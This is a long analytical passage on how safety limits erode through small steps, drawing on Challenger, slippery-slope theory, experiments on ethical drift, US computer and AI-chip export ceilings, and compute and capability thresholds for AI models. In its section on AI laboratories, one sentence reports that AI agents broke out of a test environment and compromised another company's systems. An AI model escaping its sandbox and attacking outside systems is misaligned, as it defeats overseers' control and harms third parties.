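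On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches off an O-ring in a booster joint. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, blamed holes in the protective putty and changed how workers applied it. After more damage appeared in February 1984, the engineers calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and in tests a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. Before the next flight, they classed some erosion as acceptable.

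In January 1985 a shuttle took off after several unusually cold days, with the rings at about 53°F (12°C), and more gas got past the main rings than on any earlier flight. That April a main ring in one of the nozzle joints failed completely and gas began to erode the back-up. NASA's booster managers responded with a launch constraint, a formal requirement to resolve a problem before the next flight, but then waived it for six flights in a row.

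In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan identified a repeating sequence. When a sign of danger appeared, the engineers formally acknowledged that the risk had grown, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle then flew, and its safe return became part of the evidence at the next review. Vaughan concluded that the managers had followed NASA's rules, so she looked for the cause in the organisation and its culture. Barkett and colleagues contrast this explanation with the "amoral calculator" theory, in which managers weigh the disadvantages of breaking a safety rule against the benefits and knowingly break it.

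On 27 January 1986, the forecast for *Challenger*'s launch the next morning was below freezing. Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch with the O-rings any colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature they had experience with. NASA's managers attacked the reasoning, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. According to Barkett and colleagues, schedule pressure had reversed the burden of proof, so that engineers had to show that a launch was unsafe rather than that it was safe. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

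The engineers did not have strong figures that night, partly because they considered mainly the flights with damage. Comparing every flight would have made the danger of cold much plainer. The presidential commission on the accident later did this and found heat damage on 3 of the 20 flights with rings at 66°F or warmer, and on all 4 flights at 63°F or colder.

Past success is weak evidence of safety, so Barkett and colleagues go a little too far in calling the inference from one to the other logically invalid. The 24 safe shuttle flights before the *Challenger* disaster were some evidence that disaster was not close to certain. But if one flight in 25 is fatal on average, there is still a 38 per cent chance of 24 safe flights in a row. If one in ten is fatal, the chance is 8 per cent. Past flights also provide little evidence about conditions that none of them encountered.

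The early *Challenger* history supports the third and fourth premises very well. Engineers at first accepted no erosion of the O-rings, then a little, then a calculated maximum, and each time they relied on what they had accepted before. The final decision to launch fits less well. The engineers, who understood the risk best, expected the rings to be at about 29°F, far colder than on any earlier flight. They objected, but the earlier approvals weakened their objection because managers could point to years of flights that had returned safely with damaged rings.

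### Salami tactics

None of the engineers was trying to reach 29°F, but sometimes one party knows where a series of steps is heading and keeps each one small enough to avoid a response. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed these "salami tactics" in *Arms and Influence* (1966), using the example of a child whose parents have told him to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before, and starts to wade. Soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

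When a child who has been told to stay out of the water wades in gradually, his parents remember each earlier step and can see what he is doing. They give way because a scene over wet feet seems worse to them than the wet feet. Salami tactics succeed whenever each step matters less to the defender than the trouble of resisting it, even though the steps together matter a great deal. Keeping the old figures does not solve this problem. The defender needs a way to make resistance easy or automatic, or to treat the whole series as one act and respond to that.

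Salami tactics also conflict with the small-steps argument's conclusion that nobody chose to drop the limit. A manager who plans a series of small exceptions to get round a safety policy has secretly chosen to abandon it, so the result is not erosion.

### How one law can make the next more likely

In "The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope", a 2003 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh examined the related question of when someone who likes a modest law should oppose it because of what may follow. One reason is that the first step can make the next one cheaper. A city that would never pay for a surveillance network may install cameras to catch speeding drivers, and using those cameras to watch everyone then costs little. Another is that people tend to assume existing law is justified, so a new law can change what they think is right. Volokh also describes a tolerance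 for small changes, in which voters and politicians with limited time ignore anything that looks minor.

His most surprising mechanism works even if everyone pays attention and no one changes their mind. Corner and colleagues illustrate it with identity cards in Britain. Some voters would prefer no cards, but would choose compulsory cards over a costly, muddled half-measure. Suppose voters divide as follows.

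| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | voluntary cards | no cards | compulsory cards |
| 30% | compulsory cards | voluntary cards | no cards |
| 30% | no cards | compulsory cards | voluntary cards |

In a direct vote between no cards and compulsory cards, compulsory cards lose by 70 per cent to 30. But if the government first proposes voluntary cards, they beat no cards by 70 to 30, and a later proposal to make them compulsory wins by 60 to 40. The two steps produce a result that voters would have rejected as a single step, and the largest group of voters gets its last choice.

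Voters in this example could still scrap compulsory cards, because a vote to do so would pass by 70 to 30. The slide lasts only if something prevents that vote, such as the money already spent. The example also shows that people can accept small steps for a reason unrelated to the third premise, since these voters know all three options and their baselines have not moved.

### Experiments on gradual change

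Historical cases and examples with invented voters show that small steps can succeed, but not that people accept them because they are small. An experiment can show this by taking one group through small steps and moving another to the same place in one jump. *And the next thing you know* (2025), a study of who tends to believe in slippery slopes, points out that few psychologists have studied them.

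The experiment in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) fits the third and fourth premises best. The 76 participants saw a series of photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with someone's estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 per cent of the truth. Each approval earned them 4 per cent of the estimate but had a one-in-ten chance of being checked, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was too far out. Approving a false estimate of $14 therefore earned 56 cents and cost an average of 50 cents in penalties, a mild temptation like the one an auditor faces with a valued client.

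One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14. The other group saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw identical estimates, the gradual group approved 52 per cent and the abrupt group 24 per cent. In a second study, 74 participants were asked afterwards for their own honest estimates, which averaged $11.14 in the gradual group and $10.23 in the abrupt group. The gradual group also approved more estimates in a third study, where 148 people earned nothing for approval (31 per cent against 16), and in a fourth, where 65 people earned a dollar for each correct judgement (19 per cent against 3).

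These results are probably unreliable, though they would strongly support the small-steps argument if they held up. In February 2025 Max Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website about the data behind Francesca Gino's joint papers, that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and it did not confirm the original results. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman did not have the raw data and lacks what he would need to reproduce the published results. A Harvard report found that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, according to *The Fraudulent Science of Success*, an article in *The Atlantic*. Bazerman notes in his book *Inside an Academic Scandal* that Gino maintains her innocence.

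Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, in *The slippery slope* (2015), studied people's own cheating. In one of their experiments, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 students solved mathematics problems in three rounds, marked their own answers and paid themselves from an envelope. Hidden codes let the researchers see who had cheated. One group could take 25 cents per correct answer in the first round, a dollar in the second and $2.50 in the third. Another group earned nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 per correct answer in the third. The last group earned $2.50 per correct answer in all three.

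Big Think quotes the researchers as saying that half of the gradual group cheated in the first round and 60 per cent in the last, while only about 30 per cent of the abrupt group cheated once they could. If the three groups were equal in size, that is a difference of about seven people. The researchers think people excuse a small offence easily and then find the next excuse easier. In another of their experiments, asking people to think about risks and bad outcomes just beforehand prevented the cheating.

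In bribery, small steps seem to make a large one less likely. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), by Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, reports four experiments in which severe corruption was more likely when people met the opportunity at once than when they had already done something slightly corrupt. Pacific Standard's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* describes one with 86 students, who played the head of a construction company bidding for public contracts. Some could first invite an official to a banquet and only later offer him a private holiday, while others could offer the holiday straight away. The odds of offering the holiday were 4.82 times as high in the abrupt group. If 20 per cent of the gradual group had offered it, for example, about 55 per cent of the abrupt group would have done so.

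Nobody has fully explained why cheating and bribery differ. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crimes and misdemeanors*, an article on the psychologist Shu Zhang's work, describes the evidence as mixed, since some people behave worse after a minor lapse and others try to make up for it. The students in both sets of experiments were deciding about their own conduct, so the results don't show whether a reviewer would let someone else's conduct worsen. The only experiments discussed here that tested this are the ones Bazerman has disowned.

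In experiments that David Levari and colleagues published in *Science* in 2018, people judged hundreds of dots, one at a time, as blue or purple. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. They also began to count a wider range of faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to object to harmless research proposals when unethical ones did. Neither warning people about the effect nor paying them to be consistent stopped it.

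The reviewers became stricter as the situation improved, but this need not count against the small-steps argument, which concerns situations that get worse. When the researchers reversed the dots experiment and made blue dots more common, people's idea of blue narrowed. Levari later traced the effect to people rating each item against the range and mix of items they had recently seen. This explanation is close to the third premise, and it suggests that reviewers would grow more lenient as risky models became normal and stricter as they became rare. The effect may be weaker for reviewers of an AI model, however, because they have weeks, colleagues and a written standard, while judging a dot takes a moment.

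### Whether AI laboratories are drifting

Because the experimental evidence is so limited, much of the case for drift inside AI companies depends on comparison with earlier disasters. Barkett and colleagues (September 2026) find four causes in the *Challenger* accident, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

They use *Challenger* mainly to illustrate production pressure and false assurance from past success, and Three Mile Island to illustrate structural secrecy, where an organisation's ordinary divisions keep information from the people who need it. The plant's operators had become used to handling small faults informally, without reporting them. When a relief valve stuck open, the operators misread what was happening, and information that might have helped had never reached the people who could act on it.

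The 737 MAX shows how independent oversight can erode, because Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the regulator that was meant to check Boeing's work. Of the three cases, it is also the clearest example of small steps adding up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down in rare conditions. It then gave the software more authority and let it depend on a single sensor, and each change came with an assessment that it was acceptable. The *Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that the original safety analysis had assumed the software could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, but the final version could move it by 2.5 degrees.

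Barkett and colleagues believe all four causes are present at the leading AI companies. They see production pressure in the race between laboratories and between the United States and China, which forces people who urge caution to argue against those who urge speed. They see false assurance when a company treats good test scores and an uneventful release as proof that both the model and the tests are sound. For structural secrecy, they cite safety researchers who resigned publicly and complained that products came first. This evidence is biased because it comes from employees who were unhappy enough to resign, though several independent accounts of the same decision would be harder to dismiss.

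Barkett and colleagues' evidence is strongest on oversight. AI companies write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean, much as Boeing did for the regulator. But the regulator's independence from Boeing had weakened over decades, whereas Barkett and colleagues describe AI governance as embryonic, so "erosion" is an odd word for the lack of AI oversight. Their broader point still holds. In a young industry without settled standards, whatever companies normally do becomes the standard, so a reviewer may have only the last accepted state to compare with.

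We cannot tell from the three disasters how often drift leads to one. Suppose 1,000 organisations drift and five have a catastrophe. Someone who investigates only the catastrophes will find drift in every case, and would find the same if there had been 500. To estimate the danger, researchers would also need to count the organisations that drifted without harm and those that faced similar pressure and didn't drift. The organisations that didn't drift include some that researchers at Berkeley studied in the 1980s. These were aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, which ran dangerous operations with very few serious accidents.

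Barkett and colleagues accept this limit and say they chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare, so the process is probably not unique to NASA. But the review doesn't show how often normalization occurs either, because researchers tend to look for it where they already suspect it.

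AI companies differ from NASA in ways that could make drift more or less likely. Engineers could measure O-ring damage to a thousandth of an inch, but nobody has a comparable measure of how close a model is to causing serious harm, so warning signs about a model are easier to explain away. But AI companies employ many people whose job is to worry about these risks and who, unlike NASA's managers, have spent years reading about how organisations like theirs fail. Vaughan's account gives some reason to doubt that awareness is enough, since the *Challenger* engineers knew about the O-ring problem and had written to their managers about it.

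A visible failure could interrupt the process, because false assurance depends on nothing going wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Barkett and colleagues treat the incident as confirmation of their concern. But shuttle engineers also had alarming incidents in 1984 and 1985, and each time they found a reason to keep flying. Whether such an incident interrupts normalization depends on whether the company, at its next review, treats it as a reason to stop or as a new kind of event it can tolerate.

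### When a slippery-slope argument is sound

People find some slippery slope arguments more convincing than others, even though many textbooks list the slippery slope as a fallacy. In another experiment by Corner and colleagues, 60 students rated warnings about euthanasia, identity cards, newspaper deliveries and the ending of postal deliveries to houses with vicious dogs. They were more convinced when the warning described a likely route to the bad outcome, and when the outcome was worse. Under decision theory, both are good reasons to give a warning more weight.

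In the simplest version, someone should refuse a first step if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H* > *B*,

where *p*₁ is the probability of the bad outcome after the step, *p*₀ is its probability without the step, *H* is the harm and *B* is the benefit of the step itself. Suppose the benefit is worth 10, the harm is 1,000, and the step raises the probability from 2 to 4 per cent. The expected extra harm is 20, so refusing is right even though the slide will probably never happen. If the probability would be 4 per cent either way, refusing gains nothing. People who warn about slopes often give only *p*₁.

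A slippery-slope argument also becomes weaker as the number of steps grows. If the outcome depends on ten steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of following the one before, the chance of reaching it is only 35 per cent. An argument can overcome this by identifying a mechanism that drives every step. The reviewer's rule of comparing each request with the last is such a mechanism, because it allows the twentieth rise of 9 per cent just as it allows the first.

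A sound argument must also explain why nothing would stop the slide partway. Even her rule would not produce a slide if one colleague kept the original figure and had the authority to refuse. Voters could reverse the identity-card decision, and parents can insist on dry feet even if it causes a scene. Someone who warns that one more release will lead to models that help make weapons should therefore say which of the four mechanisms is at work, and why an outside auditor, the number in the published policy or an alarming incident would not halt the slide.

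## Thresholds stated as numbers, and why they move

A numerical limit in a published policy can prevent gradual erosion only if the people who set it don't change it. Numbers look like the firmest kind of limit because anyone can compare a measurement with them, but they can still be raised. Between 1993 and 2002, the US government raised its ceilings on computer exports from 195 to 190,000 in the same unit, and it gave a reason for each increase. The small-steps argument begins with someone setting a limit in advance, so it matters which kinds of limit people can keep to afterwards.

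### Why "none" is easier to defend than "not much"

Thomas Schelling, who used the wading child to show how small steps defeat a rule, thought the limits that survive in war are the ones that stand out, such as a river, a border, or the difference between using a weapon and not using it. Enemies can rarely negotiate over weapons, so each has to guess where the other will stop. Two armies can both understand "no gas" without talking. If one of them used a little gas, they would have to agree on how much, where and against whom, and for each question other answers would be just as good.

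A limit that marks a difference in kind is harder to erode in small steps. The limit is zero, so nobody has to remember last year's figure. There are few borderline cases, and the first step over the line is conspicuous, so the defender knows when to respond. If the limit is instead 50 on a scale from 1 to 100, someone who proposes 51 can fairly ask what is special about 50, and once 51 is accepted, the same argument can be made for 52.

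But a ban on a whole category often forbids too much. A small nuclear weapon can do less damage than a large raid with ordinary bombs, so a ban on all nuclear weapons sometimes rules out the less destructive choice. Schelling accepted this, and thought the distinction worked because people everywhere expected it to. A rule that AI models must give no help with biology would be easy to check, but it would also deny help to vaccine researchers. People who find a rule too broad press for exceptions, and once one is granted, people argue about how many more to allow.

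Some AI limits can be yes-or-no, such as whether a developer has published a model's weights. But most dual-use limits concern how much ability is too much, so they need a point on a scale. Such a point can last if the link between the number and the harm is stable. A car at 30 miles an hour is about as dangerous to a pedestrian as it was decades ago. A ceiling on uranium enrichment can similarly rely on physics, but in computing the link between the number and the harm changes every year.

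### US ceilings on computer exports, 1993–2006

The United States restricted exports of powerful computers because buyers could use them to design weapons as well as to forecast the weather. In a report for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) point out that the designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules. More sophisticated weapons need far more calculation, and a country with data from past nuclear tests can use computers to reduce the number of further tests.

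The limit was set in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculated each processor's theoretical speed, adjusted it for the length of the numbers the processor handled, and combined the results for the whole machine. In 1993 the Clinton administration decided to raise the definition of a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 2,000. A trade-press article of the time, Tech Insider's *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*, reported that industry lobbyists had sought exactly that level in six weeks of meetings with officials. Japan, the other main producer, would go no higher than 1,500. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), the rule that took effect the following February, used Japan's figure, though the United States kept seeking 2,000.

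From January 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 held about 50 countries that worried officials, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Exporters needed a licence to sell them a computer above 2,000 MTOPS for military use or above 7,000 for civilian use. The civilian ceiling then rose five times in under six years, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson and the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress.

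| Announced | Civilian ceiling for Tier 3 (MTOPS) | Machines or arguments that officials cited |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | US machines at this level would be beyond control by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Makers were selling servers and workstations by the million |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | New mass-market processors were due within six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | A 26,000-MTOPS machine was due in early 2001 |
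| January 2001 | 85,000 | MTOPS no longer gave a meaningful standard |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors were coming |

In August 2000 the government also abolished the separate military ceiling, which had been lower.

The 1996 threshold was based mainly on a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense departments. It concluded that American machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence for this conclusion. The study assumed that a computer became uncontrollable after two years on open sale, partly because makers lose track of machines that customers replace. Past American sales were therefore part of the reason for allowing more. GAO's own inquiries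 suggested that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from non-American makers without restrictions.

Nobody had assessed how the newly permitted machines would help a potential enemy's weapons programs. According to a former official, the Defense Department did no threat assessment because it had not been told to do one. Scientists at the nuclear laboratories had already gathered relevant information, but it played no part in the decision. Computer export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. Exporters illegally sent 17 machines to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, for which an IBM subsidiary paid a fine of $8.5 million. Investigators could identify the breach because the new rule still barred such sales.

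Congress responded with a law requiring the president to justify each later increase in the threshold in a report covering the availability of comparable machines abroad, every potential military use at the new level, and the effect on national security. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) found that the August 2000 report dealt with only 22 of 172 known military uses at or below the new ceiling. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range the government was about to stop controlling. The August report did not assess how any of these uses would affect American security.

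Those who saw the rises as sensible updates also had good evidence. When the Commerce Department carried out the 1999 increase, it cited the millions of servers and workstations sold worldwide. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 ceiling an exporter could have needed a licence to send an office computer to China. Buyers could also link cheap machines into clusters, and by 2000 engineers had used parts on general sale to build clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, well above the ceiling of 28,000. The Lawrence Livermore nuclear laboratory warned that ignoring this created "a false sense of security".

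If a threshold isn't updated as computers improve, it can stop separating powerful computers from ordinary ones. In 1994 exporters needed a licence to send Iran or Syria a computer of 6 MTOPS or more, and the regulations still included an anti-terrorism control at 6 MTOPS in 2006. By then officials were comparing that level with the Intel 386, a processor from the 1980s. A threshold that low can still make sense if the aim is to keep nearly all computers from a country.

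Clusters were harder to run than to build, so they did not settle the dispute. IT World Canada reported that when the government proposed raising the ceiling to 190,000 MTOPS, it told Congress that other countries would supply such systems if American firms did not. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) objected that the increase would let countries buy machines they had struggled to build. GAO later concluded that the executive branch had revised the ceilings several times without adequate justification.

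Each rise was a revision, since the government announced it and gave reasons. The smallest was 40 per cent and the largest tripled the ceiling. Officials approved the rises after comparing the ceiling with the machines that industry expected to sell next, not because each rise looked modest beside the last. The ceiling therefore followed the market upwards. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Revises Computer Export Control Regulations* describes reviews about every six months from 1998.

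Whether this was erosion depends on what the ceiling was for, and according to GAO it had two purposes. One was to keep a military lead over potential adversaries. That aim is relative, so a ceiling that rises as everyone's computers improve can still preserve the lead. The other was to deny countries the technology for weapons of mass destruction. That aim gives no reason to raise the ceiling, because designing a warhead does not take more computing power when office computers improve.

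The danger at a given level of computing power may even increase. In June 1998 the US Energy Department found that India and Pakistan could make better use of machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS because their nuclear tests that May had given them data. A ceiling based on this danger should have gone down, but thirteen months later the US government announced that it would raise the military ceiling for both countries from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS. Separate rules still restricted sales to particular weapons laboratories.

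In April 2006 the US government stopped using MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) as its unit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives the reasons. MTOPS treated clusters of ordinary processors much like specially built vector supercomputers, even though the vector machines are better suited to some military calculations. The new measure counts only high-precision arithmetic and multiplies the speed by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The ceiling was 0.75 weighted teraflops, where a teraflop is a trillion operations per second, so a vector machine reached it at about 0.83 teraflops (0.75 ÷ 0.9) and a non-vector machine at 2.5 (0.75 ÷ 0.3).

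This revision was more thorough than earlier ones. Officials studied which features mattered in the computers that the defence and energy departments used for their own weapons work. They also considered Chinese clusters that already ranked among the world's fastest computers. Even so, GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's report did not fully meet the law's requirements.

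### AI chips since 2022

Export limits returned to prominence in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said the aim was to hinder China's military modernisation and surveillance. The government had already told the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD in August 2022 to limit some exports (Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*, 2022).

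The new unit was total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. The main threshold was 4,800, but at first it applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia soon began selling versions with slower connections to China. In October 2023 the government dropped the condition about connection speed and added a second threshold at 1,600 TPP. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) suggests that officials feared Chinese companies would train large models on greater numbers of weaker chips. A threshold of 1,600 alone would have covered gaming chips, so the second threshold also took account of a chip's performance per unit of area.

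The 2023 revision made the limit stricter, so officials do not always move thresholds in the direction sellers want. But the new thresholds were still fixed numbers, and CSET's *A Growing Yard* describes how they could begin to cover central processors, the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers, as those chips get faster. Officials had left central processors off their list of chips the rule was meant to control, perhaps because they didn't expect them to become so fast for years.

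Nvidia then designed the H20 for China to stay below the new thresholds. It was slow at training but good at running finished models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argued in *The H20 Problem* that the US government should stop the shipments because Chinese buyers were putting the chips in supercomputers, a use that other rules restricted. Soon afterwards Nvidia disclosed that the government had taken the same view. Later in 2025 the government let sales resume in return for a share of the revenue.

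In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 of these chips, or roughly 16,000 TPP each, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The decision kept the threshold but changed how officials review applications to export chips above it. They had started from a presumption of denial, but from January 2026 they would consider the H200 and similar chips case by case.

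Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the new policy's conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity the seller shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and buyers had to screen their own customers. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

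Officials may not have applied the conditions strictly. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three unnamed people, that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. According to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*, *New York Times* reporters visited one approved buyer's listed address and found an empty building. If these accounts are accurate, the way officials handled individual cases was weakening the rule, and nobody could have seen this from its text.

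In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Sales then grew, and in the quarter that ended on 25 October Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. About 600,000 more H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, because Beijing was restricting imports to help its own chipmakers. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed products but did not explain why.

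Meanwhile, Chinese companies had been renting computing capacity on chips they could not buy. Earlier guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that supplying computing capacity was not an export, since the customer receives no chip. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for chips rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as data centres there served customers in China. A limit on shipments therefore became much less effective, although its number, wording and enforcement at the border stayed the same.

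A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends the controls to rented computing. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the rule a significant policy shift and questions whether existing law gives the bureau the authority to impose it.

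In December 2026 the controls were tighter in some respects than a year earlier and looser in others, which is poor evidence for a steady erosion of limits. The government could still approve sales of H200 chips to China, but Nvidia had stopped selling them there. The government had never approved sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The new rule on renting was in force, but the bureau was accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and existing data-centre operators had 90 days to obtain a licence.

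### Limits on training compute

Governments also use training computation to decide which AI models need closer attention. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer then has extra duties. In the United States, the 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models uses the same number. The executive order set a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

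Koessler and colleagues consider compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, but a developer can measure it easily and predict it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. They recommend using it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve further examination.

If an ability takes *C* operations to produce at the start and training efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the same ability takes *C*/*g*ᵗ operations after *t* years. Suppose efficiency triples each year. An ability that once took 10²⁵ operations would take 10²⁵/3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁴, two years later. A developer could then build the kind of model that worried legislators with a ninth of the threshold amount of computation, and the presumption would not apply.

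More and more ordinary models would cross the threshold. If a mid-sized company uses 10²⁴ operations today and its budget buys four times as much computation each year, it will use 1.6 × 10²⁵ in two years. Its model would then exceed the threshold, even if many competitors had offered something similar for a year.

Moving the number can correct only one of these errors. Lowering it to 1.1 × 10²⁴ would cover the small models that had become dangerous, but also many harmless ones. Raising it would exempt the ordinary models but miss more of the dangerous ones. Legislators have to decide what the threshold is for, as officials did with computers. The number should fall as efficiency improves if the aim is to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, but it should rise if the aim is to examine the few most advanced models because nobody yet knows what they can do.

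A threshold on training compute misses some sources of ability. Developers can improve a finished model by giving it more computing time for each answer, or train a small model on the output of a larger one. The threshold therefore works best when officials use it to choose which models to test and can also examine models below it.

### From acceptable risk to a test score

A capability threshold avoids the problem of efficiency because it concerns what a model can do, however the developer trained it. The level must still be justified. Koessler and colleagues would start from an acceptable risk, which regulators in some older industries already state as a number. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death from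 a plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

For an AI model, the derivation might start from the number of people who attempt some kind of serious cyberattack. Let *N* be the number of attempts a year, *u* the increase in the chance of success when an attacker has the model's full help, and *s* the share of attackers whom safeguards keep from getting that help. The model then adds *N* × *u* × (1 − *s*) successful attacks a year. If *R* is the most that society will accept, the ability is tolerable as long as

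*u* ≤ *R* / (*N* × (1 − *s*)).

Suppose there are ten attempts a year and the limit is one extra success in a decade, so *R* is 0.1 a year. Without safeguards, the model may raise each attempt's chance of success by at most one percentage point. With safeguards that stop 80 per cent of attackers, it may raise the chance by up to five points. If the number of attempts then doubles, the permitted increase falls to 2.5 points. The capability threshold has moved up and then down for reasons anyone can check, while the acceptable risk has stayed the same.

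An estimate of *u* could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use such calculations to inform decisions for now, but rely mainly on capability tests.

Test scores are also subject to error. Suppose the threshold is success on half the tasks in a test, and a model completes 45 out of 100. If the tasks are independent, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so the model's true rate is probably between 35 and 55 per cent. The developer cannot tell from this result whether the model is over the threshold. A test with 1,000 tasks would narrow the range to between 42 and 48 per cent. But more tasks won't correct the score if the testers use poor instructions or lack the right tools, because every score will be too low, and a user may find a better method after release.

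A safety buffer allows for test errors by requiring action below the real threshold. It should be at least as large as the possible error plus the most a model could gain before the next test. If scores may be 10 points too low and each new model gains up to 7, a developer that wants to act before 50 must act at 33. This works only if everyone treats 33 as binding. Once a few models have passed it without harm, staff may start to see the buffer as room they can use, much as Space Shuttle engineers came to accept a calculated amount of O-ring damage.

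Tests can also saturate, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the results no longer distinguish between them. A low score on an easy test can be good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but a score of 98 per cent may show only that the test is no longer useful. The developer then needs a harder test and has to decide which score on it matches the old threshold. If 50 on the old test corresponds to 20 on the new one, keeping the limit at 50 makes it much weaker.

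### Who has to prove what

The model that completed 45 tasks out of 100 could have a true success rate as high as 55%. If the developer must rule out that the model has reached the 50% threshold, the developer has to treat the threshold as crossed. If the policy applies only when someone has shown that the model is over 50%, the same result does not trigger it.

If the published limit is a score of 50 and the test has a margin of error of 10 points either way, a developer that has to rule out danger would act on any score above about 40. One that waits for proof of danger would act only above about 60. A company could therefore weaken its limit by 20 points, without changing the published number, by switching from the first rule to the second. Someone who checked only the published number or only the test scores would not notice.

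Which rule is better depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *M* be the harm from missing a real danger and *F* the cost of adding safeguards to a harmless model. If *p* is the probability that the model is over the threshold, a developer should act when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a danger does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent, which is much closer to ruling out danger than to waiting for proof of it.

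However, ruling out danger becomes harder as models improve. Models start to score near the top of tests that once showed a clear lack of ability, and the developer can no longer prove that any strong model is safe. Every new model would then need the full safeguards, even though many of these models would never have helped an attacker. As with Schelling's lines, the objection is that the rule forbids too much and people will press for exceptions. A developer can respond by building better tests or by shifting the burden of proof back to those who fear the model, but only better tests add knowledge about the danger.

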